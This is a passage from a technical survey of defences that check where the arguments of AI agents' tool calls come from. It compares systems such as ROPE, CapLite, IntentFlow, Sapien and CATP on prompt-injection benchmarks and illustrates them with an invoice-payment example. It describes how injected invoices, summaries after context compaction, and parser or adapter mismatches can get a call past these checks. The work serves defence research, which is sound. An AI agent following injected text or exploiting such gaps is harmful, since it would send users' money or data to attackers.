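Agents completed more harmless tasks with PACT than with CaMeL on all five models tested. Using GPT-4o-mini, for example, they completed 46.4% with PACT, 30.9% with CaMeL and 59.8% with no defence.

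The evidence on security is weaker. The results table shows no successful attack against PACT, while the text reports 96.3% security for two of the models. The test had only 27 attacks, so the discrepancy is one attack for each of those models. The undefended agents withstood 24 to 26 of the attacks, so PACT could stop at most three more.

On 20 real MCP tools, the automatic pipeline was 87.1% accurate for roles and 77.4% for origins. Some of these errors only block harmless calls. Giving a tool's output too much trust is more serious, because every later check then relies on the wrong tag. Fan and colleagues consider this the most important remaining failure. In a seven-day trial with 15 tools, PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 harmless calls, but 13 attacks are too few to show how often such an error would matter.

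### Matching values against trusted text

A wrong origin for almost one value in four is too many for a payment tool. Much of the difficulty lies in reconstructing how the model arrived at a value. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, skip this reconstruction, which makes their check simpler and cheaper. The system looks for the proposed value in texts that it has reason to trust:

- the user's request and verified identity
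- messages from a source that the user named, if the platform has authenticated the sender
- protected fields in the user's own records, such as the order numbers in a purchase history

ROPE treats an unsigned web page or file as one untrusted block, even if the user named it, because anyone may have written part of it.

Before the agent reads anything, a language model called the *router* reads the user's request and chooses a rule for each sensitive argument. A rule may require the value to occur in the request, or may also allow it to come from a named source or the user's records. The router can instead limit the argument to a set of values, such as one particular account. It leaves free text unrestricted. Because the router never receives web pages, emails or other tool results, text injected into them can't influence its choice.

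Ordinary code then checks each call. A value must occur whole in a trusted text, meaning the characters on either side can't be letters, digits or joining marks such as hyphens, so "paper.example" does not match inside "northgatepaper.example". If an argument is a list, every item must match. An attacker can't change the decision on a given value by rewording the injected text, because ROPE doesn't look for suspicious wording.

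Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which later steps often depend on what the agent finds. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, 49.6% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 28 tasks when not under attack. With ROPE, 0.3% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. With DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan made from the request, it completed 11.

Choosing rules for each request accounts for much of this result. When the researchers required every value to come from the request, the agent completed 18.3% of the tasks. When they accepted any value the agent had read, 30.6% of attacks succeeded.

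The router therefore has to be good. Replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini-3-Flash as the router raised attack success from 0.3% to 5.8%. Ma and colleagues could reduce attack success to zero by ignoring any rule looser than a reviewed default, but with the cheaper routers the agent then completed only 15 to 18.3% of the tasks. A company that uses a cheap router should accept the lower completion rate, because without the default the security of a payment depends on the router's judgment.

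Across all tests with a standard attack, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which involves no tool call. Another 21 used a content argument, such as the text of a message. In one of these, the user asked the agent to send a colleague, Alice, a summary of an article, and the article told the agent to send her a link. The agent sent the link, and ROPE allowed it because the user had named Alice. A rule against outside text in the message would have blocked the link, but it would also have blocked the summary. In the other seven, the user had let text that an attacker could write fully determine a sensitive value.

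### Rules from tool schemas, and labels from a policy author

ROPE uses a language model to choose the rules for each task, and a model also drafted its list of sensitive arguments, which the researchers reviewed. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) does both jobs with fixed code that reads each tool's name, description and argument schema. Verbs such as "get" mark a tool that reads, and verbs such as "pay" mark one that changes something. CapLite refuses any tool whose verb it doesn't recognize.

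For tools that change something, CapLite treats every argument as authority-bearing unless the schema shows that it is free text, a date or time, or a choice from a fixed list. An authority-bearing value must exactly match something the user stated, such as an email address, a number or a phrase of up to eight tokens (roughly, words). The agent must also commit to its changes before it reads any tool result, so injected text can't add a payment. But an outside document can still influence a payment's date, because dates are exempt.

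In tests of 15 mostly small models on the AgentDojo benchmark, none of 13,935 attacks succeeded. The share of harmless tasks completed fell by more than half, but the origin rule caused only a small part of the drop. In a test on eight of the models, removing the component that enforces the rule raised completion by 5.6 percentage points and let 106 of 7,432 attacks succeed. Small models often left out a necessary step when they had to commit to a plan in advance.

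*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) instead relies on a person to write the policy. That person lists the arguments that need an origin check and labels the fields of each tool's output as trusted or untrusted. AgentCap refuses a listed argument if only untrusted content supports it, but accepts the argument if its value also occurs in trusted task context, such as the request. It therefore correctly accepts the name "Northgate Paper", which Maria typed and the invoice repeats.

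The table compares each system with the same agent undefended. It can't rank the systems, because the benchmarks and models differ.

| System | Test | Successful attacks: none → system | Harmless tasks completed: none → system |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 27 → 0 | 59.8% → 46.4% |
| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 49.6% → 0.3% | 46.7% → 36.7% |
| CapLite | AgentDojo, average of 15 models | 16.7% → 0% | 59.4% → 28.1% |
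| AgentCap | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | Down 3.1 points |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | Down 7.2 points |

AgentCap lost the fewest harmless tasks, but its results come from single runs. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, its losses were 11.7 points with GPT-4o and 5.9 with GPT-5.4. AgentCap also requires certain steps to precede a payment and forbids risky combinations of tools, so the drop in successful attacks can't be attributed to the origin check alone. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o used arguments the policy author hadn't protected or output fields the author hadn't labelled.

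### Values that match no source

A check that looks for a value in trusted text rejects a correct value that doesn't appear there. Suppose Maria asks the agent to pay two invoices together and types both amounts, €500 and €300. The total, €800, isn't in her request, so ROPE would refuse it under a rule that requires the value to appear there.

Reformatting causes the same problem, since "1,240.00" doesn't match 124,000 cents. In Ma and colleagues' runs without attacks, ten tasks failed because the agent had reworded a value such as an event title or an address.

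The normaliser can avoid many of these refusals by comparing canonical forms. CapLite does this simply, by ignoring differences in capitalisation and extra spaces. For sums of money, the normaliser should parse the numbers in the trusted text and compare amounts instead of characters. It should be especially careful to avoid false matches, because an origin rule is a permit rule and a false match could wrongly allow a call.

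When an argument must be calculated, such as the total of two invoices, the agent can instead name the invoices and leave the addition to trusted code. The code then gives the total the merged labels of both amounts, as in PACT.

### Values that match by accident

Short values have the opposite problem, because a simple search would find the amount 1 inside "100". ROPE's rule about neighbouring characters and CapLite's exact comparison both prevent this.

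A whole value can still match for the wrong reason. If Maria types "Pay invoice 3071", the number 3071 occurs whole in her request, so an origin check would also accept it as an amount. Her limit would stop a payment of €3,071, but a manager's might not. The normaliser should record what each number in the request represents and accept an amount only if the user stated it as one. Long identifiers such as IBANs are much less likely to match by accident.

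Descriptions are even riskier. Xu and colleagues tried a looser version of CapLite that accepted a record's identifier if the record's name matched a phrase in the request. When they planted records with matching names, the attack succeeded in 23 of 103 attempts, so they rejected the idea. Maria's request has the same weakness, since any outsider can send her a document called "March invoice".

### Trusted tools that return outsiders' text

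Maria's mailbox tool is the company's own software, but outsiders wrote much of the text it returns. If the normaliser labels that text only by which tool returned it, it will label a forged invoice as company data.

Labels therefore have to apply to individual fields. In a purchase history, for example, the platform generates the order number, but the seller writes the product description. ROPE trusts only the fields that the tool's schema identifies as the user's own data, and trusts nothing in the result if the schema doesn't separate them. This is a sensible default for any normaliser, because unlabelled fields let some attacks through AgentCap.

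The agent can also contaminate a trusted record, for example when injected text makes it add a fraudster to the supplier register. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues let the agent write a value to a trusted field only if the platform generated the value, or if the value passed a check at least as strict as every check that will later rely on that field. They prove that if the records are trustworthy at the start of a task, this rule keeps them trustworthy throughout. An edit to the supplier register would therefore need an origin check at least as strict as the one for a payment.

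### Labels lost between steps

An agent may read a web page, pass it to a summarising tool and copy a value from the summary into a payment. If the normaliser records only the latest source, the value seems to come from an internal tool. PACT avoids this by keeping every earlier source in the tag. When Fan and colleagues turned this off in a controlled test, PACT stopped 80% of the attacks instead of all of them.

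A lookup can also hide where a value came from. Suppose the agent reads an instruction in the invoice to pay from account OP-02, then finds OP-02 in the company's account list. A rule that accepts values from trusted company records will accept OP-02, even though the agent looked it up only because the invoice named it.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard, SARA, that deals with this case. SARA uses a language model to check each tool result for text that urges an action, then records the proposed values and the arguments they would fill. For example, it treats an email address as a proposed recipient if the address appears in an instruction to forward a report, but as ordinary data if it is listed as contact information. If a proposed value appears again in a later tool result, SARA doesn't count the repetition as support. It would therefore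 refuse OP-02 as the source account unless Maria's own request supported it.

With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, 0.06% of attacks succeeded against SARA, compared with 0.65% without this rule. The rule had little effect on how many tasks were completed, but SARA as a whole reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 72.5% to 66.7%. It offers no guarantee, because the model that has to recognise the proposal may miss it.

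Labels are hardest to keep when information outlives the task. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave persistent memory and summaries to future work. Until someone solves this, the normaliser should store labels outside the conversation, as with runtime context, and treat any remembered value without a label as external.

### An account number found only on the invoice

Ma and colleagues report a harmless task that ROPE couldn't complete. A user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it as the bill instructed. The payee's IBAN appeared only in the bill. ROPE refused the payment because a forged IBAN would have had the same origin as a genuine one. Of the 96 failed runs in which ROPE refused a call with no attack present, 83 similarly involved a value found only in text an attacker could have written.

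Maria's payment normally avoids the problem, because Northgate's bank account number comes from the supplier register. But if Northgate is a new supplier, or has changed banks, the correct number may appear only on the invoice.

Asking Maria to confirm the number, as CapLite does when a value occurs only in a tool result, would not establish that it belongs to Northgate, because she would be checking it against the same invoice. Her confirmation would show only that she wants to send the payment to that number.

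Authenticated email is somewhat better. Maria named Northgate, so if the platform has verified the sender's address, ROPE could accept an account number in the message itself, though it would still reject one in an unsigned attachment. Verification also doesn't help if a fraudster has broken into Northgate's mailbox. A digitally signed invoice is stronger evidence if the company already knows which signature belongs to Northgate.

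Without such a signature, the normaliser should fail closed and send the new account number to whoever maintains the supplier register. That person can call Northgate on a phone number already on file, or find one independently for a new supplier, and then update the register. This delays the payment, but only once for each new account number.

The amount raises the same question every month, because the €1,240 figure appears only on the invoice. A strict origin rule would refuse every invoice payment unless the clerk typed the sum. The risk is smaller, though, if the payee's account comes from the register, because a false amount then sends too much money to a real supplier, and Maria's limit caps the payment at €2,000. The company could reasonably accept an amount from the invoice as long as the payee's account comes from somewhere else.

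| Argument | Where its value came from | Origin rule |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Maria's request | Must come from the user |
| Payee's bank account | Supplier register, starting from the name Maria gave | Must come from the register |
| Amount | The invoice | May be external if the payee's account comes from the register |
| Source account | The company's account list | Must come from that list |
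| Memo | Maria's request and the invoice | No restriction |

The source account is still a weak point. Maria didn't name one, so the rule has to accept any account from the company's list, which contains both OP-01 and OP-02. If the model picks OP-02 by mistake, even without injected text, the value's origin is acceptable but the account isn't what Maria asked for.

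## Working out what the user authorized

Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2027), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, call a value like OP-02 *trusted-but-unauthorized* because it comes from an acceptable source but the user never asked for it. In their example, a user tells an agent to send a quarterly summary to "my manager". If the agent copies a stranger's address from a web page, a check on where the address came from blocks the email. If the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory, the same check lets the email through, because the directory is a trusted source.

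This can happen without an attacker, for instance when a directory is out of date or the agent relies on an old email thread. An insider could also cause it by planting a document. To catch such a value, the normaliser has to compare it with what the user's request permits.

### Turning a request into permitted values

Ameur and colleagues' IntentFlow system writes the permitted values into an *intent contract*. The contract lists the action the user asked for, the argument roles that need protection, and the expected recipient, file path, participants, date, query and endpoint (the address of the service or database that a call contacts). The language model GPT-4o-mini drafts the contract from the request. Ordinary code then parses the dates, treats the participants as a set, puts database queries into a standard form and removes any field that the chosen tool doesn't have.

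People often describe what they want instead of giving an exact value, so IntentFlow resolves descriptions using two lists that the researchers compiled by hand. The alias directory has 15 entries with 77 aliases, and maps "my manager" to one email address. The endpoint registry does the same for 11 endpoints with 46 aliases, and also follows redirects and detects look-alike host names. If a description isn't in the directory, IntentFlow blocks the call or asks the user, unless the request itself contains the value the agent proposes.

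A real company would need a larger directory that takes into account who is asking, since "my manager" means a different person for each employee. The normaliser should therefore look up the phrase using the user ID from the login session.

Maria asked the agent to pay the March invoice from Northgate Paper. Her contract could look like this:

| Maria's words | Permitted value | Where the normaliser gets it |
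|---|---|---|
| "Pay" | Create a payment | The application's fixed mapping |
| "Northgate Paper" | Supplier S-0417 and the bank account on file | The supplier register |
| "The March invoice" | Invoice 3071, for 124,000 cents | The accounts system, if staff have registered exactly one unpaid March invoice from S-0417 |
| (No source account) | OP-01 | The company's default for supplier payments |

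"The March invoice" is the hardest of these to resolve. Because outsiders can send documents to Maria's mailbox, the normaliser should search only the invoices that staff have registered in the accounts system. It can then compare the amount in the call with the registered total, which is the permitted amount. If the search finds no invoice or more than one, the normaliser should prompt Maria for clarification or fail closed.

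Maria didn't name a source account, and the normaliser shouldn't treat that as permission to use any account on the company's list. If the company sets OP-01 as the default in advance, a call that names OP-02 doesn't match the contract, whether the model chose OP-02 by mistake or because of injected text. Maria can still pay from OP-02 if she asks for it.

### IntentFlow's rule for a safe argument

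IntentFlow requires an authority-bearing argument to pass a check on intent and a check on origin. For an argument *a* with value *v*, an intent contract *I* and a provenance policy *P*, the argument is safe exactly when

*IntentAuthorizes(v, a, I)* and *ProvenanceAllowed(v, role(a), P)*.

For each argument in a call, IntentFlow does the following:

1. It finds the argument's role and converts the value to canonical form.
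2. It traces the value to its source, checking lists item by item.
3. It compares the value with the contract and the source with the provenance policy.
4. It decides whether to allow the value, rewrite it, ask the user or block the call.

The strictest decision on any argument applies to the whole call. Content arguments may take their values from documents.

The intent check passes if the canonical value equals one that the contract lists for that argument or a closely related argument. It also passes if the request contains the value word for word. IntentFlow accepts any fragment of the request, so a request that mentions "manager@company.com" also authorizes "ager@company.com", a different mailbox. ROPE's rule about neighbouring characters would prevent this, but a check that matched only whole values would still accept OP-02 if Maria wrote "pay from OP-01, not OP-02". The normaliser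 should therefore compare each argument only with the value that the contract assigns to it.

The conversion to canonical form applies NFKC, removes invisible characters, decodes percent codes and deals with look-alike characters. If the normaliser replaces look-alikes before testing for equality, an address with a Cyrillic letter can match the authorized Latin one, a false match that the Unicode standard warns about. To be safe, either the tool must receive the converted value or the normaliser must reject the original. IntentFlow blocked all eight attacks in the study that tried to bypass its normalisation.

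The stricter, "hardened" version of IntentFlow also blocks unknown tools and unresolved endpoints, and parses database queries to find dangerous ones. Before the tool runs, it uses a hash to confirm that the call hasn't changed since it was approved.

### What the IntentFlow tests measured

The main test had 200 attacks on four tools, which send email, create calendar events, write files and query databases. Each attack had a matching harmless task, and every version in the table completed all 200 harmless tasks.

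| Check | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 200 of 200 (100%) |
| Origin only | 101 (50.5%) |
| Intent only | 74 (37.0%) |
| Intent and origin, without hardening | 48 (24.0%) |
| Hardened IntentFlow | 24 (12.0%) |

None of the 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments or the 34 on database queries succeeded against hardened IntentFlow. The 24 attacks that succeeded all changed content, such as an email's subject or a file's text, so the 12.0% figure depends on how many content attacks the researchers included. Two more versions of the test gave the same figure, but only because the task generator always produces the same number of these attacks.

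On its own, the intent check stopped all 126 attacks on recipients, participants, file paths and endpoints. The origin check added at most 16 blocks, for attachments and dates, and the parser stopped the attacks on queries. But the contract was always correct in these tests. The origin check might matter more when the contract contains mistakes, but Ameur and colleagues did not measure this.

A second test used 50 attacks with values that came from trusted sources but that the user had not authorized. The origin check alone let all 50 through, and hardened IntentFlow let none through. The origin check's result follows from the test's design, since the check does not reject values from trusted sources.

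A more informative comparison is with a simplified copy of CaMeL's check, which accepts a value only if the request contains it word for word. It also stopped all 50 attacks, but it refused 16 of the 50 harmless tasks because the user had described a person or an endpoint instead of giving the exact value. IntentFlow completed all 50 harmless tasks. This suggests that a contract without alias resolution would be secure but annoying to use. The registry also contributed to security, because the version without hardening, which lacks the registry, let through all ten attacks on endpoints.

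The results have serious limits. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers supplied the correct contract for each one (which they call *oracle intent*) and declared every argument's role in advance. In the main test, they also gave IntentFlow labels identifying the documents that contained injected text. The percentages therefore measure how well IntentFlow compares values, but not how well it interprets what people write.

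Ameur and colleagues reran the 400 tasks of the main test with contracts written by GPT-4o-mini, and no decision changed. They conclude only that these tasks don't really test the model's reading. They never ran the whole system with both model-written contracts and inferred roles.

A smaller test used 20 attacks and 20 harmless tasks adapted from AgentDojo. IntentFlow stopped every attack but completed only 15 of the harmless tasks. In the other five, the registry resolved a description to a different web address from the one the task used. A simplified copy of Progent, which relies on a list of permitted domains, stopped 19 attacks and completed all 20 harmless tasks. For an agent with a few known destinations, a list of permitted domains may be enough.

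The researchers also reused 110 attacks and 50 harmless tasks from the main test, this time with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The model proposed a corrupted call in 17 of the attacks, and IntentFlow blocked all 17. It let 48 of the 50 harmless tasks run.

### Blocking an unclear request or asking the user

The researchers ran a separate test of endpoints, with 30 attacks and 30 harmless requests, to compare ways of handling unclear cases.

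| If the endpoint is unclear | Successful attacks | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Block the call | 0 of 30 | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
| Allow the call | 5 of 30 | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
| Ask the user | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 (93.3%) |

Allowing unclear calls made the agent less safe and no more useful. The researchers also tested asking the user, but they simulated a user who always answers correctly. In the test with 50 trusted-but-unauthorized values, the version that asks the user referred 40 of the attacks to this simulated user, and the researchers counted all 40 as blocked. A real user who approves requests out of habit could let many of them through. Maria is also more likely to notice a wrong account if the application asks "Pay from OP-02, which holds customers' deposits?" than if it asks her to approve `send_payment`.

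### Two defects and the missed roles

When Ameur and colleagues checked IntentFlow's decision logs, they found two defects in the code that prepares inputs for its authorization rule. Both had affected every version they tested. First, the code kept the punctuation after a web address, so a full stop at the end of a sentence became part of the endpoint, which can cause a missed match. Second, it compared a list as a single string, so a list with an attacker's address added at the end could pass, which is a false match on an authority-bearing argument. The researchers fixed both defects, and IntentFlow now requires strict equality with the contract.

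The role of each argument is another such input. The researchers wrote down the roles for the four test tools, but for other tools IntentFlow has to infer them from the argument's name and context. On 150 arguments from six outside connectors, it missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones.

A missed role is dangerous because IntentFlow then treats a recipient or path as content and skips the strict check. The perfect score on 134 attacks therefore doesn't carry over to a tool whose roles nobody has declared. CapLite's default is safer because it treats arguments as authority-bearing unless the schema shows otherwise. For a payment tool, a developer should declare the roles because there are only a few arguments.

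### When a model fills in the facts

IntentFlow uses a model to interpret the user's request and ordinary code to read the tool call. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a model for both tasks and passes what the model extracts from the tool call to a formally verified policy.

VeriGuard first turns a plain-language security rule into a policy function, a short program that allows or denies an action. A model writes the function and the conditions it must meet. Automatic tests look for mistakes, and then a program called Nagini tries to prove that

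*{pre} p {post}*,

which means that if the conditions *pre* hold before the function *p* runs, the conditions *post* hold afterwards. VeriGuard revises the function until the proof succeeds or it reaches a limit on attempts.

At run time, the function needs arguments, such as a list of recipients. VeriGuard uses a language model to extract them from the agent's prompt and output, and any other available context. Miculicich and colleagues chose a model because the data may be unstructured, and fixed code would be less flexible.

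The proof does not show that the extracted values are correct. In an example from VeriGuard's instructions to the policy-writing model, a text contains a request to email alex@example.com and a person named Dona. The extraction tool returns alex@example.com and dona@example.com, but the second address does not appear in the text. If the email tool looks up Dona in a contact list and finds a different address, the policy function will have checked an address that the tool never uses.

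VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks on the ten agents in the Agent Security Bench from 50–64%, depending on the model, to zero. A simpler guard, which asked a model whether the agent had complied with the policy, also reached zero, but agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, they completed 85.1%, against 68.3% with the simpler guard. The benchmark's attacks were written to mislead agents, but the extraction model reads much of the same text, so an attacker who knew about it could address it directly. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that using a model for interpretation and fixed code for the rules may not be enough against sophisticated attacks.

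Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose a more general normaliser for a company's AI systems. They work for SuperAgentX AI, which makes such software. UPA's normaliser accepts tool calls, plain-language requests and other events, and turns each into a principal, action, resource, context and metadata. The event's context contains the user's identity, session and tenant, separately from the requested operation.

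Such a record is too general for some rules. In one case, a user asks the system to summarise an uploaded employee contract. The normaliser records "User" as the principal, `llm:input` (sending text to a model) as the action, "EmployeeContract" as the resource and "EnterpriseContext" as the context. The policy allows the request but requires the system to remove personal data and passwords first. That rule depends only on the kind of document, but a rule about whose contract the user may read would depend on which contract it is and who the user is, and the record includes neither.

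Raghav and colleagues state that every event has exactly one record and that identical events always produce identical records. This property makes decisions repeatable but not necessarily correct, because a normaliser that always chose the wrong contract would also satisfy it. The property is also hard to guarantee if a model interprets the request, since hosted models can give different answers to the same input.

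UPA also lets models supply facts during evaluation. In one example, a model estimates how likely a request is to contain an attack, and a rule denies the request if the estimate reaches 0.80. A mistaken estimate can only fail to stop a request that another rule already allows. In a banking example, though, an agent may put a temporary hold on a transaction if the fraud risk is "High". If a model supplied that rating, a mistaken or manipulated answer would let the agent place a hold it otherwise couldn't.

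### Judgements that can only narrow a permission

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine from Google that restricts what a model's judgement can do. Before the agent starts, a model writes a policy for the task, seeing only the user's request and the tools' documentation. This protects it from injected text, as with ROPE's router. The aim, which the paper calls *policy integrity*, is for the policy to reflect the user's intent. The model can still misunderstand the request, and a vague request produces a broad policy.

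A Sapien policy specifies which sequences of tool calls the agent may make. If the user asks for a refund to "the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to someone who appears as a sender in last week's transactions, and only in an amount that appears there. The recipient comes from the data, but the policy set the test for a valid recipient before the agent read any of it. The policy should also require the sender and the amount to come from the same transaction. Otherwise, someone who sent one cent could be refunded the €500 that another person sent.

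Code can't check some conditions, such as whether an email summarises a document faithfully. For these, the policy can send another model a yes-or-no question about specific values. The answer can only tighten the policy.

This can be written with sets. Let *F* be the calls that the coded conditions allow, and *J* the calls that the judging model approves. The calls that can run are

*F ∩ J ⊆ F*.

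Even if injected text persuades the model to answer yes every time, the agent can't make a call outside *F*. If the model wrongly answers no, the agent fails to complete a legitimate task, which is annoying but safer. A company can therefore work out the worst case by assuming that the model always answers yes, without knowing how reliable it is.

VeriGuard has no such limit. It allows a call *x* to run exactly when *R(m(x))* is true, where *R* is the verified rule and *m(x)* is the model's reading of the call. If the model misreads a forbidden call, *R* can accept it, however carefully *R* was verified.

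The limit is useful only if *F* is small. Suppose a policy let the agent pay any account as long as a model classified the payment as reasonable. It would meet the formal condition, but *F* would contain every possible payment. For Maria's invoice, the coded conditions should fix the supplier, bank account, source account and amount. A model could then check whether the memo describes the invoice, and if it wrongly approved the memo, the worst result would be a payment with an incorrect memo.

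Sapien can also leave part of a policy open. If a user asks the agent to complete the items on a to-do list, Sapien writes the rules for those items only after the agent has fetched the list. The list can then influence what the agent may do, as the user intended, but anyone else who can edit the list can influence this too.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien's policies by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether the policy would permit any version of the attack. The policies ruled out 93 to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62 to 85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. Agents' task success rates stayed within a few percentage points of their rates without Sapien. On Toolathlon, Sapien ruled out twice as many attacks as a simple list of permitted tools, but it would still have permitted 15 to 38% of them, so a company would want its own fixed rules for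 payments.

### When a summary takes the place of the request

All these systems must identify which text is the user's request. In a short conversation, they can read the latest user message. In a long one, the application may replace earlier messages with a model-written summary, a step called *context compaction*.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the application inserted the summary as a user message. A program that takes the latest user message as the request would then treat the summary as the request. The summary also contains material from documents and tool results, so an outsider's text can pass for the user's instructions. This can happen even if the model that writes the summary and the program that reads it both work as designed.

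In one test, a user gave an agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from an attacker and contained a different account number. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Progent, which uses a model to derive permissions from the request, permitted payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases when it read the summary, but never when it read the user's own messages.

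Progent's own integrations derive permissions once per session, but Fei and colleagues changed it to derive new ones for each request. Agents completed 7 of 60 second tasks when permissions were fixed at the start, and 41 of 60 when Progent updated them. Fixing the permissions avoids the problem with summaries but makes agents much less useful in long conversations.

Another test showed that the summary's position caused the error. When the summary took the place of the user's message, the new permissions named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases. When the application presented the same kind of summary as a tool result, they named it in none of 28 cases.

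A better summary would help only up to a point. Let *p_L* be the probability that a system permits a value from a legitimate record, and *p_A* the probability that it permits one from an attacker's record. If the system sees only text, with no separate information about who wrote it, then

*p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)*.

The right-hand side measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. If a forged invoice looks exactly like a real one, the system must accept both equally often. Fei and colleagues found that the most capable models usually flagged injected instructions in their summaries but rarely flagged false data, which is consistent with this limit.

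The normaliser therefore needs a reliable record of who wrote what. Fei and colleagues define *request integrity* as a condition on the text an authorization system receives after compaction. That text must either be empty or contain every authenticated item the session has received so far, unchanged and in order. The authenticated items are the user's messages and the output of any tools the company has chosen to trust.

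Their remedy gives the agent and the authorization system different texts:

1. When a user's message arrives, the application attaches a tag that only someone with a secret key can produce. The tag covers the message, the session and the message's number.
2. At compaction, trusted code copies the tagged messages word for word and signs the complete list. The agent still receives a summary.
3. Before deriving permissions, a gate checks the tags, the order and the number of messages. If any check fails, it passes on nothing, and the agent may make no calls.

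Each of the three checks prevents a different error. Without the tags, a forged message could get in. Without the order check, an old message could replace a newer one. Without the count, a user's message cancelling a payment could go missing.

Fei and colleagues reran 40 attacked tasks in which the agent read the summary as a user message. With the gate, the number of successful attacks fell from 7 to 0, and the number of completed user tasks rose from 9 to 13. The checks took less than half a millisecond per request. The gate doesn't help when the user doesn't specify the recipient, which is why the permissions still covered the attacker's call in five of the 40 cases. The tests replayed recorded sessions, and nobody has yet built the gate into a commercial agent.

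The tags are necessary only if the messages pass through files that the agent can change. Maria's company could instead store her messages in a database that the agent can't write to, and the normaliser could read them from there. If the agent asks a question and she replies "yes, go ahead", the application should store her answer with the exact values it showed her, because her words alone don't identify a payment.

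Suppose Maria's conversation is compacted before the agent has paid Northgate, and the summary lists OP-02 as the account she wants to pay from. The normaliser ignores the summary and reads her original message, which names no account. It therefore applies the default, OP-01, and refuses the agent's call to pay from OP-02.

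## Keeping the checked call and the executed call the same

Suppose the agent now writes a corrected call that names OP-01, and the engine permits it. The decision is right, but the call still has to reach the payment tool, and the tool has to interpret it. If the tool reads a different amount, or a program between the engine and the tool changes the account number, the company makes a payment that the engine never checked.

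### Two readings of the same text

A tool call leaves the model as JSON text, which the model provider's software, the gateway, the policy engine and the tool may each parse again. They can read the same text differently because the JSON standard, RFC 8259, leaves some cases open. For example, it recommends but doesn't require that the names in an object be unique, so parsers may treat a repeated name differently. If a call contains two fields called `amount`, the policy engine could check one sum while the tool pays the other.

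Parsers also differ on types, with some converting the text "1240" into a number and others rejecting it. Many store every number in a floating-point format that is exact for whole numbers only up to about 9 quadrillion, so a 17-digit account number can come out with a different last digit. Tools should therefore take identifiers as text, even when they contain only digits.

Undeclared fields cause a third kind of disagreement. A tool's schema normally accepts fields it doesn't mention, unless its author forbids them. One program may drop such a field, while the next passes it to the tool.

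Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, found that such disagreements are common among the programs that handle tool calls and can make an executor run a call that nobody approved. They propose parsing the call once, keeping only the fields in the approved schema, and passing the resulting object to the executor. If an argument itself contains JSON text, the same parser has to process that too.

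When the normaliser and the tool run in one program, the normaliser can pass the object in memory. When they communicate over a network, it has to write the object out as text again, with each name appearing once and each value in one form, so that the tool has no ambiguities to resolve. If it forwarded the model's original text instead, the tool would have to resolve the same ambiguities again and might resolve them differently. A cryptographic tag over the new text and the call's ID lets the tool detect whether anything changed in transit or the arguments belong to a different call.

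Dropping an argument can change what the call does. For example, if the model adds `draft: true` to a call to a payment tool that has no such argument, and the normaliser drops it, the tool makes a real payment. For tools that change something, the normaliser should therefore still reject any call with an argument it doesn't recognise. The approved schema should also be the version the company reviewed, since a tool server can publish a new one at any time.

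### Information lost before signing

Once there is only one object, the normaliser can compute its *digest*, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever any part of the object changes. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, describes a system that uses digests and signatures to give auditors evidence of authorization decisions. It works with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Before a tool runs, CATP does the following:

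1. An adapter converts the agent's request into a standard action record.
2. CATP evaluates the policy and computes digests of the policy and the record.
3. It writes the decision and both digests to a log, in which each entry also contains the digest of the previous one.
4. It returns permission only after the log entry is safely on disk.

CATP can later issue a signed receipt for the decision, along with the log up to that entry. An auditor can check the receipt without access to the original computer. In Zhou's measurements, the check before each tool call added a median of about 85 milliseconds.

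The weak point was the adapter for Codex, which joined a command's list of arguments into one string with spaces. Zhou tried this with `printf`, which prints "a b" when given the single argument "a b", but "ab" when given the two arguments "a" and "b". After the adapter had joined the arguments, the two commands looked identical, so they received the same record and digest.

This is a false match, and nothing that happens later can repair it. If *n* is the adapter and *H* the digest function, then

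*n(x) = n(y)* implies *H(n(x)) = H(n(y))*.

If the adapter joins a command's arguments with spaces before hashing them, a permission to delete one folder called "old invoices" would have the same digest as a command to delete two folders, "old" and "invoices". A signature over that digest is valid for both commands, and an auditor can't tell which one the agent requested. The adapter should keep the arguments as a list.

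Zhou used hand-written requests and did not show that current versions of Codex send commands in this form, or that anyone could exploit the defect. Another test used a rule against writing to a `secrets` folder. The rule blocked Claude Code's call because its file-writing tool puts the path in its own field. The Codex test request put the path inside the text of a patch. The adapter never extracted it, so the rule had no path to match and CATP allowed the write.

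Zhou also found a defect in the program that verifies receipts. Each receipt repeats several fields from its log entry. The verifier checked that the signature was valid and that the log was intact, but it didn't check whether five of the repeated fields matched the log. Using a test key, Zhou signed receipts that contradicted the log about the decision, the tool, the reason, the matching rule or the time, and the verifier accepted all five.

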